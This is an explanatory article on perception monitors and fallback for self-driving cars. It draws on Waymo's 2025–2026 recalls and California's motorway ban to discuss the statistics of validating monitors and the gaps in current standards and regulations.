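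Retraining also changes the network's internal activity, so a monitor that compares this activity with stored values needs new stored values. With the old ones, the monitor may raise alarms on ordinary roads. If engineers then raise the alarm threshold, the monitor may miss real errors.

A trial in a few cars catches only frequent errors. If 100 cars each drive 100 hours without an error, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that errors occur less than once in about 3,300 hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars drives 3,300 hours in about 50 minutes, so it could still have errors almost that often.

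Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 was probably a case of this. The earliest affected software was released on 20 August 2025, according to the NHTSA filing, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. The filing's description of the defect also mentions features that keep cars from impeding priority vehicles. Such a feature may have made cars start moving again while the bus was still loading.

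The repair may not have worked either. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the new software had failed to stop cars from passing school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the software.

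### Thirteen cars in closed motorway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned motorway construction zone. Five more such entries followed on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing them the next day, nine days after the first, according to the NHTSA filing for recall 26E035. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures.

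Despite these measures, on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The committee restricted motorway driving again the next day.

In the filing, Waymo says the May entries may have happened because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A perception monitor could help only with the recognition failure. If the car recognised the cones and drove between them to avoid something else, its perception was working and it chose the wrong manoeuvre, as with the flood in San Antonio.

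Waymo's safety board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars, all those with the fifth-generation system that could drive on motorways without a person at the wheel. In the NHTSA version of the filing, dated 17 June, Waymo promised software that would avoid construction zones and detect when a car was inside one. It had begun installing the software on 16 June, four weeks after the motorway restriction, and finished on 29 June. Waymo started returning cars to motorways on 25 June, although *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported their return only at the end of July. The earlier date may refer to drives without paying passengers.

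The remedy gives construction zones higher priority and lowers the car's speed in them. These changes are reasonable, but they could cause new errors. A car might react less to a real hazard beside the cones, or slow down in fast traffic for roadworks that aren't there. A company would need indicators for both errors before it could call the update an improvement.

### The relapse in autumn

The problem came back within about three months. Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to the recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Nobody was hurt. The last three entries came after another fix, a software change on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling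 Its Vehicles*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV's spokesman cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and said these had continued after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May incident. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers the permits for both passenger service and driverless testing. If the fleet had tracked entries into closed lanes with a bound of zero, the count would have exceeded that bound on 1 October, 41 days before the ban.

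In one of the two incidents the DMV named, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter dates it to 5 November in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but KQED, writing on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits the three entries on 9 November. If the later date is right, the DMV was reacting to a failure of the newest software.

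In the other incident, a Waymo car tried to drive past a "traffic break" on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that somebody can clear debris ahead. The lane beside a police car looks open, and almost always would be outside a traffic break.

By 17 November, Waymo had also taken its cars off motorways in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its cars kept driving on ordinary streets. This put the whole fleet in a degraded mode, with people making the decision instead of a monitor and a mode rule. Waymo could do this without diagnosing the fault, and the restriction applied to every car, including those that would never have met a closed lane.

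Two days later, Waymo filed two recalls. The one for closed lanes, 26E086, still had no final remedy at the end of November. Some press accounts say it covers "over 4,400" cars, but the exact figure in the recall documents is 4,488, which Rivers and Hale (2026) also give in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The figure is higher than in June because Waymo included its sixth-generation system and apparently its whole driverless fleet.

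The second recall concerned people directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, then something briefly hid the officer from view, and the car was involved in a collision. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. The case resembles the earlier example of an officer stopping traffic at a green light. Once she is out of sight, nothing in the current image shows that the car should keep waiting, so a car needs a memory of the previous few seconds to act correctly, and a monitor that checks one frame at a time would not detect the error.

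### How many situations a proof needs

California's restriction stays in place until Waymo shows that its corrective action works. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Neither account includes the number of closures the cars would have to handle correctly.

Statistics gives a minimum. Suppose a monitor misses a share p of unsafe situations. The chance that it catches n independent situations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that it misses less than 1%, the developer needs enough situations that a monitor with p = 0.01 would pass by luck at most 5% of the time:

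0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 situations without a miss. One miss raises the number to 473.

| Claimed miss rate | Situations needed, no misses | Situations needed, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Good monitors can fail this test too. One that misses 0.5% of unsafe situations, half the permitted share, has a 78% chance of missing at least one in 299. The developer then has to extend the test rather than repeat it with a fresh 299 situations until the monitor passes, because even a bad monitor would eventually pass.

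Finding the situations takes far more driving than the table suggests. If a car meets one every 10,000 hours, as in the earlier example, finding 299 takes about 3 million hours. A fleet of 4,488 cars driving 12 hours a day would need eight weeks. Somebody also has to find the situations without relying on the monitor's alarms, or the count will leave out the ones the monitor missed. Strictly speaking, the count starts again with every change to the network or the monitor, so a company that updates its software every month would never reach 299.

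The situations also have to be independent. The 13 entries in the June recall happened on only three days, and the seven cars of 18 May ran the same software in the same region. They are much weaker evidence about closures in general than 13 separate cases would be. Similarly, if a hundred cars pass the same row of cones correctly, that shows only that they can handle that row.

Waymo's relapse shows how misleading a quiet period can be. The company returned to motorways on 25 June, and the first autumn entry came 98 days later, on 1 October. If there were no entries in between, a simple calculation would have put the rate below one in 33 days with 95% confidence. There were 11 entries in the next 40 days. Motorway driving may have increased over the summer, there may have been more roadworks in autumn, or a later release may have made the cars worse. To let others tell these explanations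 apart, Waymo would have to publish entries per closure encountered for each software version.

### Situations that nobody can collect

The 299 situations must also resemble the ones the monitor will face. A developer can stage known hazards, such as lorries in fog and mattresses in the road, but not unknown-unsafe situations. If all 299 come from known categories, the 1% limit holds only for those categories.

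Fleet data can suggest how often cars will meet kinds of unsafe situation that haven't been recorded yet. The Good-Turing estimate, a statistical method, approximates the chance that the next case will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases so far. Suppose a company has recorded 300 unsafe situations, and 24 of them were the only one of their kind. By this estimate, about 8% of future unsafe situations will be of a kind it hasn't seen. If its monitor misses 1% of situations of known kinds and half of those of new kinds, it will miss 4.9% overall, and about four fifths of the misses will be new kinds.

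The estimate depends on how finely people divide situations into categories. It also relies on the world staying the same, which is doubtful for a fleet that keeps adding cities. But a company can track whether the share falls from year to year. If it doesn't, longer testing on the old categories won't help much.

### What the standards and regulations require

Six texts matter most for monitoring and fallback. ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are industry standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in road vehicles and is a "publicly available specification", a preliminary ISO document. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft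 of a broader regulation on automated driving systems and sent it on for a final vote in June. On that timetable, the regulation can take effect in January 2027 at the earliest.

| Text | What it requires | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | A process for finding new hazards in the field after release | None; the developer sets its own targets |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety measures for AI during operation, and a new assessment after changes | None |
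| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Safety performance indicators that feed back into the safety case | Bounds required, but the developer chooses them |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Recognising the limits of the ODD, reaching a minimal risk condition, reporting from the field | An indicative target for the whole vehicle |
| UN Regulation 157 | Detecting conditions that shorten sensor range, handing over to the driver, stopping if the driver doesn't respond | Several for range and fallback |
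| UN regulation on automated driving systems (draft) | A safety case, fallback to a minimal risk condition, monitoring in service | None for monitors |

None of the six sets a maximum miss rate, false-alarm rate or detection delay for a perception monitor. A developer could comply with ISO 21448 or UL 4600 using a monitor that catches 30% of serious errors, as long as the developer claims no more than that in the safety case and the remaining risk is acceptable. This flexibility makes sense because a car with three kinds of sensor may not need as good a monitor as a car with only cameras. But an assessor has to judge each company's bounds individually, and the public can't compare them.

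UN Regulation 157 comes closest to a numerical rule. For systems limited to 60 km/h, the sensors must cover at least 46 metres ahead. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre, except in a severe failure. The manoeuvre should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. The car must also detect weather that shortens its sensor range and respond, for instance by slowing down, but the regulation doesn't specify how quickly or how reliably. A monitor like Tesla's, which reacted to glare or fog only just before a crash, would therefore defeat the purpose of this requirement without breaking a numerical limit.

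The EU regulation's indicative target is one death in 10 million hours of operation. Using driving data alone to show with 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 4,488 cars driving 12 hours a day would need a year and a half to cover those hours. A developer therefore has to combine driving data with simulation, track tests and arguments about the design. The target is also a weak test of monitors, since a car with very good perception can meet it even if its monitor is poor.

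California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials can electronically request that a company direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Companies whose cars violate such a restriction risk losing their permits. The two-minute limit is far shorter than the 55 minutes Waymo took to react during the San Francisco power cut, but it starts only when an official sends a request, so somebody still has to notice the problem first.
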